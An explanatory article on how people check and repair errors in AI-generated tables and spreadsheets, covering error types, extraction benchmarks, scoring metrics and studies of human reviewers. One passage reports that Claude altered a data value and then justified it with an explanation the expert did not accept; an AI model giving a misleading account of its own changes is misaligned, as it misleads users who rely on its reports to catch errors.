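# How people verify and correct errors in AI-generated tables and spreadsheets

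## What is there to check in a table made by an AI?

An AI-generated table is one produced by a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model may have copied the table from a document, calculated new figures from data, or built the table as part of a workbook (a spreadsheet file with one or more sheets). People use such tables for budgets, sales reports and research data, and somebody usually has to check them before others rely on them.

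How many errors there are to find depends a great deal on the task. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Anthropic's Excel add-in five business problems from teaching and research. The two stronger Claude models built correct spreadsheets, except that one changed a number in the data. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) set a much harder test of 70 requests from professionals about complete data files, where an answer passed only if it met every item on an expert's list. The best of 20 model set-ups, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed on 38.3% of its attempts. The pass rate would probably be higher in everyday work, since the professionals built each task around a job on which AI models had already failed them. The answers were also text, not tables. Still, a person who receives a spreadsheet from an AI can't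 assume that it is right, and needs something to check it against.

### The parts of a table

Suppose a drinks company prints this table in its half-year report. The figures are invented and are in thousands of dollars. The column letters and row numbers are those a spreadsheet would add.

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Product | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun |
| 2 | Hot drinks | | |
| 3 | Coffee | 120 | 150 |
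| 4 | Tea | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | Cold drinks | | |
| 6 | Juice | 45 | 54 |
| 7 | Iced tea (a) | | 30 |
| 8 | (a) On sale since April | | |

Each box is a cell, and its address comes from its column and row, so coffee's sales for April to June are in C3. "Apr–Jun" is a column heading and "Coffee" is a row heading. A reader needs both headings to know what the number 150 means. "Hot drinks" is a subheading, which labels a block of rows (here rows 3 and 4). Row 8 is a note explaining that B7 is empty because the company had not launched iced tea yet. An AI can get any of these parts wrong, and a correct number under the wrong heading is a false statement about sales.

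Unlike a cell on paper, a spreadsheet cell can contain a formula that calculates the value it displays from other cells. If D3 displays 270, it may contain the formula `=B3+C3` or the typed number 270. If someone later corrects C3, the formula recalculates, but the typed number stays the same.

Readers normally have to click on a cell to see its formula. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, watched eight people work with a prototype AI assistant that highlighted the cells it had changed. Four objected that they could see the values but not the logic behind them. They could click into each cell, but this was impractical across a large range.

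### Copying a table out of a document

Copying is the simplest job people give AI. Someone uploads the company's report and asks for the table as a spreadsheet. Every cell is correct except C6, which lists juice as 45 instead of 54.

Nothing in the copy looks odd. Juice seems to have sold 45 in both quarters, which is believable, and clicking on the cell shows only a typed number. The checker can find out in seconds whether the number is right by comparing the juice row with the same row in the report, which is the source (the document or dataset from which the AI made the table). Every copied cell has one right answer, and the checker can find it in the source. The only difficulty is the number of cells to check in a long table.

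A printed total can make checking faster. If the report gave 294 as the sum for April to June and the copied column added up to 285, the checker would know there was an error, but not which cell to fix. The difference of nine would be a clue, because bookkeepers treat a difference divisible by nine as a hint that somebody swapped two digits.

The direction of checking also matters. Suppose the AI had dropped the iced tea row. A person who checks each number in the copy against the report will tick every one. They will find the gap only if they look for each of the report's rows in the copy. Garre and colleagues describe a similar omission in a request about the tenancies in a rent workbook. The model Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that qualified only through a tenant's right to end the lease early. Those rights were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of the three. Checking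 the tenancies in the answer, however carefully, would not have revealed the missing ones.

### Calculating something new from data

A user might give the AI a correct copy of the table and ask for a column showing each product's growth between the two quarters. Growth is the change divided by the earlier figure, so the formula for coffee should be `=(C3-B3)/B3`, or 30 divided by 120. The AI might instead write `=(C3-B3)/C3`, which divides by the later figure, and fill it down the column.

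| Product | Correct growth | The AI's column |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 25% | 20% |
| Tea | −25% | −33% |
| Juice | 20% | 17% |
| Iced tea | none (division by zero) | 100% |

A checker can't look up the new column in the company's report, which contains no growth figures. Common sense doesn't help much either, because the products that grew have a plus, the one that shrank has a minus, and the sizes are reasonable. Anyone who knows which figure should be the denominator can spot the error in the formula. A checker who doesn't read formulas can recalculate one row by hand. Going from 120 to 150 is a rise of 25%, but the cell shows 20%.

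Checking one row is enough to expose this mistake, since every row has the same formula, but it wouldn't always be enough. The iced tea row behaves differently from the others because its first quarter is empty. The right formula gives an error message there, while the wrong one gives 100%.

Rows like that are worth checking separately. In 2023, Microsoft presented ColDeco, a research tool for inspecting calculated columns. In one example, a user asks for a column with the first letter of each part of a person's name. The AI's code works for people with a middle name but leaves the cells empty for the two without one. ColDeco groups the rows by how the code behaves on them, so the user can see both failures.

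All this assumes that there is a formula to read. An AI system can also run code elsewhere and paste in the results, so that D3 contains only the number 0.2. The checker then has to get the code or redo the calculation. Excel's COPILOT function, which Microsoft began testing with some users in 2025, fell between these two cases. It put a request to a language model inside a cell formula, so anyone who clicked on the cell saw the request but no arithmetic. The answer could also change over time even when the inputs stayed the same. In *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft told users to choose ordinary formulas for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility. The company later dropped the function and set September 14, 2026 as the date for withdrawing it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year*.

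### Building or editing a workbook

A spreadsheet agent is an AI system that fulfils a request by carrying out a series of actions in a workbook. For example, a user might ask an agent to forecast the drinks company's sales for the whole year. The agent adds a sheet, sums the two quarters for each product and doubles the result, giving 540 for coffee, 280 for tea, 198 for juice and 60 for iced tea.

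The iced tea line is wrong, even though the inputs match the report and the formulas calculate what the sheet's heading describes. The company sold iced tea in only one of the two quarters, so doubling the half-year figure counts the quarter with no sales twice. At 30 a quarter, iced tea would bring in 90 by December. The only clue to the error is the note in row 8.

Here the checker has no printed figure to compare with the 60 and no formula error to find. They have to decide whether doubling makes sense for this product, which takes some knowledge of the business, or at least a reading of the note. Without either, they can only judge whether 60 seems plausible, and it is not an absurd number. Someone might fairly object to the other lines too, since cold drinks may sell better in summer. Deciding whether a workbook's model fits the problem often takes professional judgment, and Grossman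 and Hsu accept that an ambiguous problem can have several "right" models.

An agent also copies and calculates along the way, so the earlier checks remain necessary. The changed number that Grossman and Hsu found was an error of this kind. It was in their largest case, which had about a hundred data values, and it changed the final result only in the sixth significant digit. The difference is immaterial for business, but it is still an error, and they noticed it because they already had a correct model of the same problem. When they asked Claude about it, Claude replied that the change made the calculation more numerically stable. Grossman, who knows the field, did not believe this. They point out that a reader without that expertise might have accepted the explanation, which is a good reason not to count an AI's explanation of its own work as an independent check.

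When an agent edits an existing workbook, the user also needs to check what it changed beyond the requested edit. In most software, the program a person runs is separate from the code behind it. Sabouri and colleagues argue that a spreadsheet has no such separation, because the agent's decisions are the values and formulas in the user's own file. The finished workbook combines many small decisions into one result, so a person checking an edited workbook also needs the version from before the edit.

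### Verification, correction and automation bias

Verification means finding out whether a table is right. Some specialists use the word more narrowly. Grossman and Hsu use it for checking whether a spreadsheet carries out its model properly, and they use *validation* for checking whether the model itself is right. In the broad sense, verification also covers the doubled iced tea figure.

Correction means changing a table so that it becomes right, and a person can verify a table without being able to correct it. The checker whose column is off by nine has verified that the copy is wrong but can't yet correct it. The repair to the growth column is one formula filled down four rows, but it leaves an error message beside iced tea, and somebody has to decide whether that cell should be blank or say "new". An attempted correction can also introduce an error, as when a reviewer mistakes the correctly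 empty cell B7 for a gap and types in a number.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. How much scrutiny is enough depends on the stakes and on what the person could have checked. Someone who accepts the 45 for juice without reading the report open on their desk shows clear automation bias. Someone who compares the two but misreads a digit has made a different kind of mistake, though the table is just as wrong. An error missed in review is therefore weak evidence of automation bias without knowing what the reviewer did.

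Accepting an answer unchecked isn't always laziness. Sabouri and colleagues cite an account of over-reliance by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accept AI output when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. If so, a reviewer would probably recalculate a single growth figure but accept a copied table of four hundred rows without checking it. Sabouri and colleagues also cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues, whose participants relied less on wrong AI advice when the system forced them to think harder, but preferred the easier systems with which they did worse.

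### Current products and their makers' advice

By late 2026 the big spreadsheet programs all have AI that can edit a file directly. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes an assistant that can draw up a plan, answer in a chat or change the workbook, using models from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI also offers its own add-in, ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets, and Anthropic offers Claude for Excel. Google (2026) announced in April that Gemini could build and edit entire spreadsheets in Google Sheets from a plain-language request.

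The makers leave the checking to the user, and their guidance varies in detail. Microsoft advises users to "review, edit, and verify anything Copilot creates before you rely on it", and to avoid Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law and medicine. Yet the company's November release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), introduce early-access accounting skills with which Copilot reconciles accounts and drafts journal entries while finance teams "focus on review and judgment". Anthropic does not recommend Claude for Excel for final client work without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification. Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets* asks users to review Gemini's plan, and otherwise gives only a general warning about inaccurate suggestions.

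Of the four companies, OpenAI gives the most concrete advice. *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* tells users to review formulas, calculations, citations and changed cells, and to duplicate the file first when the work is important. A user who followed this advice would probably catch the bad growth formula. OpenAI also warns that outputs may be incomplete, but none of the companies tells users to search the source for what the AI left out. For something like the iced tea forecast, the closest thing to guidance is Anthropic's advice to verify outputs against the organization's standards and the user's own judgment.

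The products partly show what an agent changed. Claude for Excel warns users before it overwrites existing data. Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook* describes an Excel pane that lists who changed which cell and when, along with the previous value. Since November, some test users on Windows also see Copilot's edits there in grouped summary cards, because going through them one at a time is slow. A list like this could reveal that an agent had overwritten a sales figure already in the workbook, but it would not reveal the error in the 45 for juice, which was already wrong when the AI first filled the cell.

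## What kinds of errors do AI-generated tables contain?

*TEN* (Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by the repair each one needs. A reviewer can type over a wrong figure, but a dropped row takes more work because its numbers are missing from the copy. A correct number under the wrong heading has to be moved. TEN is a Microsoft research system that turns text copied from a PDF back into a table. The researchers recorded 21 spreadsheet users repairing tables from two versions of the system, then labelled each repair by what the person did and the kind of content involved.

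### Four repairs and five kinds of content

The examples below come from the drinks company's table.

| Repair | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Something in the source is missing from the copy | The iced tea row is gone |
| Modify | A cell's content is wrong or incomplete | Juice shows 45 for April to June instead of 54 |
| Delete | The copy contains something that isn't in the source | There is a row for milk, with sales of 43 and 47 |
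| Realign | Correct content is in the wrong place | Iced tea's 30 is under "Jan–Mar" |

AI-generated tables can contain omissions, fabricated values (often called hallucinations), and misalignments. People correct omissions by adding what is missing, fabricated values by deleting them, and misalignments by realigning the entries.

An AI can easily misalign the iced tea figure when someone has copied the table from a PDF, because the clipboard often keeps the characters but loses the layout. The row then reads "Iced tea (a) 30", without showing that the first of the two cells was blank. An AI that fills the cells from left to right will put the 30 under January to March, a period before the product existed.

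The second half of each label records the kind of content as a column heading, a row heading, a subheading, a note or data (all the ordinary values). Four repairs and five kinds of content make twenty combinations, and some of the worst errors don't involve data. For example, the drinks figures carry a note that they are in thousands of dollars. If the AI leaves that note out, every number is still copied correctly, but coffee seems to have brought in $120 in three months instead of $120,000.

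Subheadings matter most where row headings repeat. One of the researchers' test documents, Mercury EV-Tech's 2024 balance sheet, has two rows labeled "Borrowings". The row under "Non-Current Liabilities" shows 2,307.82, and the row under "Current Liabilities" shows 201.30. Without those subheadings, a reader can't tell long-term debt from debt that is due soon.

The scheme describes repairs, so one error can get different labels depending on who fixes it. If two numbers are swapped, one person may drag the cells back (realign) and another may retype both (modify). When someone made the same repair all the way down a column, the researchers labelled it once, so the labels don't show how many cells were wrong. The scheme also has no category for a bad growth formula, because participants only had to match the structure and data of the original.

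Other researchers classify errors differently. *STRUCTSUM Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (Jain, Marzoca and Piccinno, 2024) separates factual errors from local and global structural errors. Its example of a local error is the value "66 years" in a column for birth dates, which a reader can recognize as wrong without opening the source. *DOCR-Inspector* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 error types across text, tables and equations. A list that detailed is useful for training a program to spot errors, but the four repairs are easier to use when describing what a human reviewer has to do.

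### Right numbers in the wrong structure

Two of the examples in TEN show how a table can mislead even when its numbers are correct. The first is from a medical article about psoriatic spondyloarthritis, a disease of the joints and spine. In the original, the name of the disease stands above two columns for two groups of patients, "≤2 years" and ">10 years". It is a subheading for that block. The AI turned it into a column of its own. Two of the seven rows, with some headings shortened, looked like this:

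| First symptom | Psoriatic spondyloarthritis | ≤2 years | >10 years | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck pain | | 1 (2) | 14 (7) | 0.20 |
| Low back pain | | 13 (26) | 31 (17) | 0.15 |

Every patient count is correct and under the correct heading. But a reader would probably read the blank column as seven missing results, and might waste time looking for them in the article.

TEN then tried to repair the table and removed the empty column. Mehrotra and colleagues say the label is back above its group, but it doesn't appear in the repaired table they print. If that is the whole output, the repair removed a subheading that had only been misplaced, and readers can no longer tell which disease the patients had. This is arguably worse than the original error, because the empty column at least looked odd.

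The second example is a list of baseball tickets. Each entry gives the stadium area, section, row, seats, price and ticket site. The researchers gave the same text to a language model twice. The first run produced seven columns, including separate ones for section, row and seats, while the second produced five, with those three combined in a column headed "Details".

The tables also use headings differently. The "Section" column contains "Section 150" in one table and "Mariners Dugout" in the other. The first table has a second column headed "Section", but it lists ticket sites. The second run shortened a remark about good views, dedicated bathrooms and concessions to mention only the views, and the first run left the remark out.

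Both runs also changed "$150ea" to "$150", an error that a reviewer who checks only the digits will miss. Without "ea" (each), someone reading either table can't tell whether four seats cost $150 or $600.

Some of these differences, such as the lost "ea" and the second "Section", are plainly errors. The number of columns is a matter of choice, because the source was a list and had no table layout to restore. Seven columns are better for sorting by row, and five are easier to read on a phone. A reviewer has to know what the table is for before deciding whether to split a column, and a score that compares the output with one fixed reference table will count a reasonable choice as a mistake.

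### What a program can find without the source

TEN includes a checker that contains no language model. It applies fixed rules to the finished table and reports whatever breaks them.

| Fault | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|
| Merged cells | Two numbers in one cell, such as "102, 205", or a word and a number, such as "Revenue 750" |
| A split number | Neighbouring cells that look like pieces of one number, such as "12" and "345" from "12,345" |
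| Unbalanced brackets | An opening bracket with no closing one, which suggests that part of the cell is missing or elsewhere |
| Empty rows | Rows that contain only spaces or nothing |
| Mixed types | Text in a column of numbers, or an ordinary word in a column of dates |

Rules like these take little compute to run on a table of any length, and a person could apply most of them by eye to a short one. On text from messy data files, the checker's warnings also raised the share of tables the model got exactly right from 60% without feedback to 69%.

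The rules also raise false alarms. In the medical table, "13 (26)" means 13 patients, or 26% of the group, but the rule for merged cells treats it as two numbers that belong in separate cells. A second language model therefore checks whether each warning points to a real error.

The more serious weakness is that all five rules concern the form of a table. The false 45 for juice is formatted like the other numbers in its column, so it breaks none of them.

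### Two scores that ignore position

To look for missing and fabricated content, the checker needs the source text as well. It calculates two scores. Coverage is the share of the source that made it into the table:

$$\text{Coverage} = 1 - \frac{|U|}{|S|}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of letters and digits in the source, and $|U|$ is the number of those that have no match in the table. The hallucination rate works in the other direction and measures how much of the table has no match in the source:

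$$h_i = \frac{u_{i1} + u_{i2} + \dots + u_{iC_i}}{C_i} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_R}{R}$$

Here $u_{ij}$ is the share of cell $j$ in row $i$ that has no match in the source, $C_i$ is the number of cells in that row, $h_i$ is the row's rate, and $R$ is the number of rows. The program averages the unmatched shares within each row, then averages the row rates. The pseudocode in the appendix counts tokens (roughly, words and numbers) instead of characters, which changes the percentages but not the kinds of error that affect the scores.

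Take a source with only two lines, "Coffee 120 150" and "Tea 80 60". It has 19 letters and digits, 12 in the first line and 7 in the second. Suppose the AI writes 97 instead of 60 for tea. Two of the 19 characters are now missing from the table, so coverage is 17/19, or 89%. One of the three cells in the tea row has no match, which makes that row's rate one third. The coffee row's rate is zero, and the average of the two is one sixth, or 17%. The same arithmetic gives the scores for other errors:

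| The AI's copy | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0% |
| Tea row missing | 63% | 0% |
| Extra row, "Milk 43 47" | 100% | 33% |
| 97 instead of 60 for tea | 89% | 17% |
| 150 and 60 swapped | 100% | 0% |

Neither score detects the error in the last row, where two numbers are swapped. The swap makes coffee appear to have fallen from 120 to 60 and tea to have risen from 80 to 150, when in fact coffee grew and tea shrank. Both scores are still perfect because every character in the source appears somewhere in the table, and vice versa, and neither formula accounts for position. The scores can also partly miss the juice error. If the program is allowed to match one source value to two cells, it counts the false 45 as correct because juice did sell 45 in the first quarter.

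The problem also occurs in real tables. Mehrotra and colleagues tested the full TEN system and a version that gave the model no feedback on 1,000 tables from medical research articles. Both had 93% coverage, but the share of tables that exactly matched the reference table in structure and content was 17% without feedback and 62% with it. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a table is correct.

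Scores that compare the output with a reference table take position into account, so a swap would lower them, but they treat all characters alike. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, give the examples of 1.12 becoming 112 and −2.8 becoming 2.8. Each error changes one character and hardly affects the score, while a harmless switch from a dash to "N/A" lowers it more. The researchers had three people rate 518 extracted tables against the originals. The most common automatic score, which counts the edits needed to turn one table into the other, correlated at 0.68 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Scores from a good language model reached 0.93. However, the raters saw possible differences that an AI had marked, which may have brought their judgments closer to the language models'.

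Zhang and colleagues similarly found that errors in cell content lowered the standard table scores only slightly, while a corrupted structure lowered them a lot. So a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the cells are right, and signs and decimal points still need checking even when the score is high.

### Misquoting a table that is correct

Besides making errors when it writes a table, an AI can also misquote a correct table it is given, for example while working out a growth rate. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a data referencing error. The model has understood the layout, but it cites a value incorrectly or leaves out part of the table that the task requires.

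The researchers call the first type an incorrect citation. In one case, a model had to find the country with the most silver medals in a medal table. It named the Soviet Union and gave it seven silvers, but seven was the country's number of golds. The Soviet Union had three silvers and Sweden had four.

The second type is omitted information. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 of the results, skipping the sixteenth, and answered 16 instead of 17. It then went through its list again more than once, and renumbered the rows from zero, but never restored the missing row. Yang and colleagues say that after a first error of this kind, a model often relies more on its own earlier text than on the table.

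Larger models make such errors too. Claude changed a number in Grossman and Hsu's largest case, which would count as an incorrect citation, and Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies in *GDP.xlsx*, which would count as omitted information.

Yang and colleagues measured how common referencing errors are by asking nine models questions about tables from Wikipedia. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, received the correct answers and judged whether each response contained at least one such error.

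| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 57.8% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 38.0% | 59.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama4-Scout | 46.5% | 55.7% |

A model that answers more table questions correctly does not necessarily quote tables more accurately. Extra training on table tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's share of correct answers from 43% to 76%, but the resulting model, Table-R1-Zero-7B, made referencing errors slightly more often.

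A model can misquote a value and still reach the right answer. Of the Qwen3-8B responses that contained a referencing error, 47% still ended with the right answer. In one, the model quoted 0.714 as 0.704 while checking whether 0.763 was higher. The error did not affect the conclusion, because 0.763 is higher than both numbers, but it would matter to someone who copied the intermediate figures into a spreadsheet.

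Qwen3-8B's error rate was 34% on questions about company financial reports, more than twice its rate on the Wikipedia tables. An instruction to use only the table and not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything slightly lowered the rate on the Wikipedia tables, from 14.0% to 12.5%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for today's spreadsheet products. Yang and colleagues report testing models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none of them leading commercial models. Among the three Qwen3 models, the rate fell steadily as size increased. Three annotators checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with about 93% of them, so a difference as small as 14% versus 16% may not be meaningful.

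An AI can avoid misquoting values by writing a formula such as `=SUM(C3:C7)`, which takes the numbers straight from the cells. The AI can still choose the wrong cells, but that is a formula error and needs a different check. The risk of misquotation is greatest when the AI does the arithmetic in its own text and enters only the results.

### How often extraction goes wrong

In a 2025 test by Mehrotra and colleagues, a GPT-4 model from OpenAI was given a plain request to rebuild tables from copied text. It exactly reproduced 30% of the tables from medical articles and 9% of those from companies' annual reports. The researchers' full system raised these figures to 62% and 22%. Financial tables were harder because they rely on position and abbreviations, so once the layout is lost, there is little to show where each number belongs. Accuracy also fell as tables got longer.

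*LIFT* (Khaitan and Tiwari, 2026) repeated the same copy-and-paste task at Microsoft with more tables. GPT-4o got 166 of 2,596 tables exactly right (6%), and 710 of 2,571 (28%) when given a second attempt to repair its own output. The study excluded cases where the model's first attempt was malformed or very poor, so the rate for ordinary input would have been lower. Although the paper is from 2026, GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results belong with the older ones.

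Today a user is more likely to upload the document itself, which makes the task much easier because the AI can use the layout. Horn and Keuper tested 21 systems on 451 tables from recent scientific papers, which they placed on newly made PDF pages. A language model scored each copy from 0 to 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 9.55 and Gemini 3 Flash 9.50, and the top systems got full marks on more than 70% of the tables. GROBID, an older tool for scientific documents, averaged 2.10.

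Models with similar average scores can make different kinds of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.02, mainly because it often left out whole tables, though the ones it did copy were nearly perfect. GPT-5 mini scored 7.14, with partial errors spread across many tables. The first kind of failure is probably better for a human reviewer, because a missing table is easier to notice than a couple of altered values in a table that looks complete.

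*PulseBench-Tab* (2026) reports a much worse result for a similar model. Gemini 3.1 came second in this benchmark but got only 28.6% of tables perfectly right. Common faults across the systems included fabricated rows, invented cell contents and shifted data. The benchmark comes from a company whose own product came first, copying more than half the tables perfectly, so the company has an interest in making competitors look unreliable.

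The gap between 70% and 28.6% also has more ordinary causes. Horn and Keuper's judge did not penalize differences in format as long as no information was lost, while *PulseBench-Tab* counted any error in structure or content, including a heading cell that spans the wrong number of columns. Horn and Keuper's pages were also clean and computer-generated, and *PulseBench-Tab* included Arabic and Korean tables, on which all the systems did worse.

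Together, the two results suggest that a person checking tables from a leading model of early 2026 would have found something to fix in between three and seven of every ten. The lower figure is probably closer for clean documents in English.

Models have more trouble extracting data from longer and more varied documents. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela (2026) tested models on 35 PDFs with 12,867 fields in total, sometimes hundreds in a single PDF. They concluded that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 were still unreliable on realistic tasks. Their scoring separates omissions from fabricated values, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

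None of these tests includes the newest models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which led the *GDP.xlsx* ranking, so current error rates are probably lower. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. When Horn and Keuper checked the Gemini 3 copies by hand, they found altered values, cells attached to the wrong heading, and misaligned headings like those that spoiled the medical table. A copy with an altered value may have no empty row or broken bracket, so a reviewer will find the error only by checking the source.

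## How do researchers study people checking these tables?

Most researchers give people a table or spreadsheet that contains an error and record what they notice, change or say. The set-up strongly affects the result. Someone asked "Is this correct?" about one number at a time will probably check more carefully than someone who opens a sales table five minutes before a meeting.

### Natural and planted errors

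Natural errors are the ones the AI made itself. Mehrotra and colleagues used them when they recorded people repairing tables from two versions of TEN. Natural errors are realistic, but researchers can't choose which ones appear. If the model keeps every subheading, the study can't show how well people notice a missing one. To work out what share of the errors people found, researchers also need a complete list of them, which means comparing every output with a reference table (one known to be correct).

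Planted errors are ones that researchers insert on purpose, so they have a list of the errors from the start. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures. The workers were told that an AI had taken the figures from company reports, but the researchers had prepared them. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the score, and four of those were wrong.

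The trouble with planting errors is that researchers tend to choose ones that are easy to plant. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) cites long experience of this in software engineering, and points out that earlier spreadsheet studies had planted few errors of business knowledge or missing logic. Changing juice from 54 to 45 takes less imagination than coming up with an error like the doubled iced tea forecast. Beck and colleagues reduced the risk by copying four kinds of error that language models had made in earlier work on emissions data.

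Aurigemma and Panko also tested whether planting errors distorts the results. They had students search for the natural errors in spreadsheets that other students had built, and the detection rates were comparable to those in studies with planted errors. This is reassuring, although people, not AI, made the errors, all in a single accounting exercise. Some error-checking programs had caught most of the planted errors in an earlier study, but the two that Aurigemma and Panko tried were almost useless on natural ones.

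Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a reviewer has missed. Suppose a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors, plus twelve that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the twelve are about 80% of the natural errors, so there were about fifteen and about three remain. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. According to research that Aurigemma and Panko cite, the method has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones.

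### What participants see, and whether they care

Mehrotra and colleagues put the correct table beside the AI's copy and asked people to make the copy match. This is a good way to study how people compare and repair tables, but it leaves out the work of finding the right page in a long report or deciding what the right table would be. Beck and colleagues also showed participants the original table on screen, but participants had to apply rules about which emissions figures count, so matching digits wasn't always enough.

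For a calculated column or a new workbook, there may be no correct version to show. Sabouri and colleagues gave 16 people two spreadsheet tasks and an AI agent to carry them out. The researchers scored the results against five requirements per task, but the participants had to judge whether the agent had done what they wanted. This is closer to ordinary office work, but it makes failures harder to explain, because a participant may have missed an error, or noticed it and been unable to get the agent to fix it.

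Participants in all three studies worked with other people's data. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their participants didn't know the data and had no personal stake in getting it right, which may have affected how they worked. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. The drinks company's sales manager would know that iced tea went on sale in April and would probably notice a first-quarter figure for it, but might also skip a familiar row that a stranger would check.

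Researchers can instead watch people check tables from their own work, but then every table is different and often nobody knows the right answers. This may be why such studies are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that empirical research on overseeing AI has concentrated on controlled studies that use "mostly artificial verification tasks" and measure success indirectly.

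Mehrotra and colleagues and Sabouri and colleagues both ran within-subjects studies, in which each participant uses every version being compared, so one unusually careful person can't make a single version look good. The drawback is that participants can carry what they learn from one version to the next. In the study by Mehrotra and colleagues, participants repaired two copies of the same table in a row, so they already knew the original when they reached the second copy. The researchers randomized the order, which stops this from consistently favouring one version. Beck and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning each person to one of eight sets of conditions, but that takes far more people.

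### What researchers record

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count of errors found | How much gets past a reviewer | It means little unless the researchers know how many errors there were |
| Ratings of effort | Whether checking feels hard | Nobody can rate the effort of finding an error they didn't notice |
| Thinking aloud | What people look for, and why they accept a result | Having to talk may change how they work |
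| Coded screen recordings | What people changed, and in what order | Silent reading leaves little trace |

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they work. Sabouri and colleagues used a variant in which participants explained after each task what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the passages that mentioned, for example, a formula, a particular cell or a mistake by the agent. These counts are a reasonable measure of how much someone understood, but a person can explain a formula fluently without noticing that it is wrong.

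Coding a recording means labelling each action by type, as Mehrotra and colleagues did with their four types of repair. They also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, the table's accuracy and the effort needed to verify and fix it. Their recordings can't show how many errors people would have found alone, because the staff member running the session gave a hint when someone missed a crucial error, such as a missing row. The hints were sensible in a study of repair, since people can't fix errors they haven't noticed.

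Sabouri and colleagues counted the problems that emerged in each session, without a fixed list of errors to compare against. Because the agent's work depended on what the participant asked for, a higher count could mean better checking or just more problems to find.

### Detection rate, undercorrection and overcorrection

When researchers do know which values are wrong, they can calculate three measures:

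$$\text{Detection rate} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\text{errors present}}$$

$$\text{Undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong values left as they are}}{\text{wrong values}}$$

$$\text{Overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right values changed or flagged}}{\text{right values}}$$

A participant in the study by Beck and colleagues who rejected three of the four wrong figures and one of the three right ones would have a detection rate of 75%, an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%. Detection and undercorrection add up to 100% here because rejecting a wrong figure was enough to count as correcting it, and only half the participants had to supply the right one. In an ordinary table, the two rates may not add up to 100%, since a reviewer may notice an error without fixing it.

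Beck and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all figures that a person judged correctly. In this example it is five out of seven, or 71%. Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on how many errors there were. Someone who accepted every figure without checking would score 43% in that study, but 99% on a table of a thousand cells with ten errors.

### How many errors are left after a review

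Suppose a table has $N$ cells and a share $e$ of them is wrong. The reviewer detects a share $d$ of the wrong cells and fixes all of those, but also wrongly changes a share $f$ of the correct cells.

There are $N \cdot e$ wrong cells at the start, and the reviewer misses a share $1-d$ of them. There are $N(1-e)$ correct cells, and the reviewer spoils a share $f$ of those. Adding the two gives the number of errors after the review:

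$$\text{Errors left} = N \cdot e \cdot (1-d) + N \cdot (1-e) \cdot f$$

The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any one study. The table has 1,000 cells. The reviewer finds 70% of the errors ($d = 0.7$) and wrongly changes 1% of the correct cells ($f = 0.01$).

| | 5% of cells wrong | 1% of cells wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 15 | 3 |
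| Correct cells spoiled | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors after the review | 24.5 | 12.9 |

The same reviewer halves the errors in the bad table and makes the good one worse. In the good table there are only ten errors to find, but 990 correct cells to spoil. The review does no good and no harm when the errors before and after are equal:

$$e = e(1-d) + (1-e)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{f}{d+f}$$

With these inputs the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.71, or about 1.4%.

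In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) expects people to make errors in 1% to 5% of cells when they build spreadsheets, and he reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than a thousand participants. The assumed detection rate of 70% is therefore somewhat generous, and detection can be even lower in other kinds of review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. With a detection rate of 30%, the break-even rises to 3.2%.

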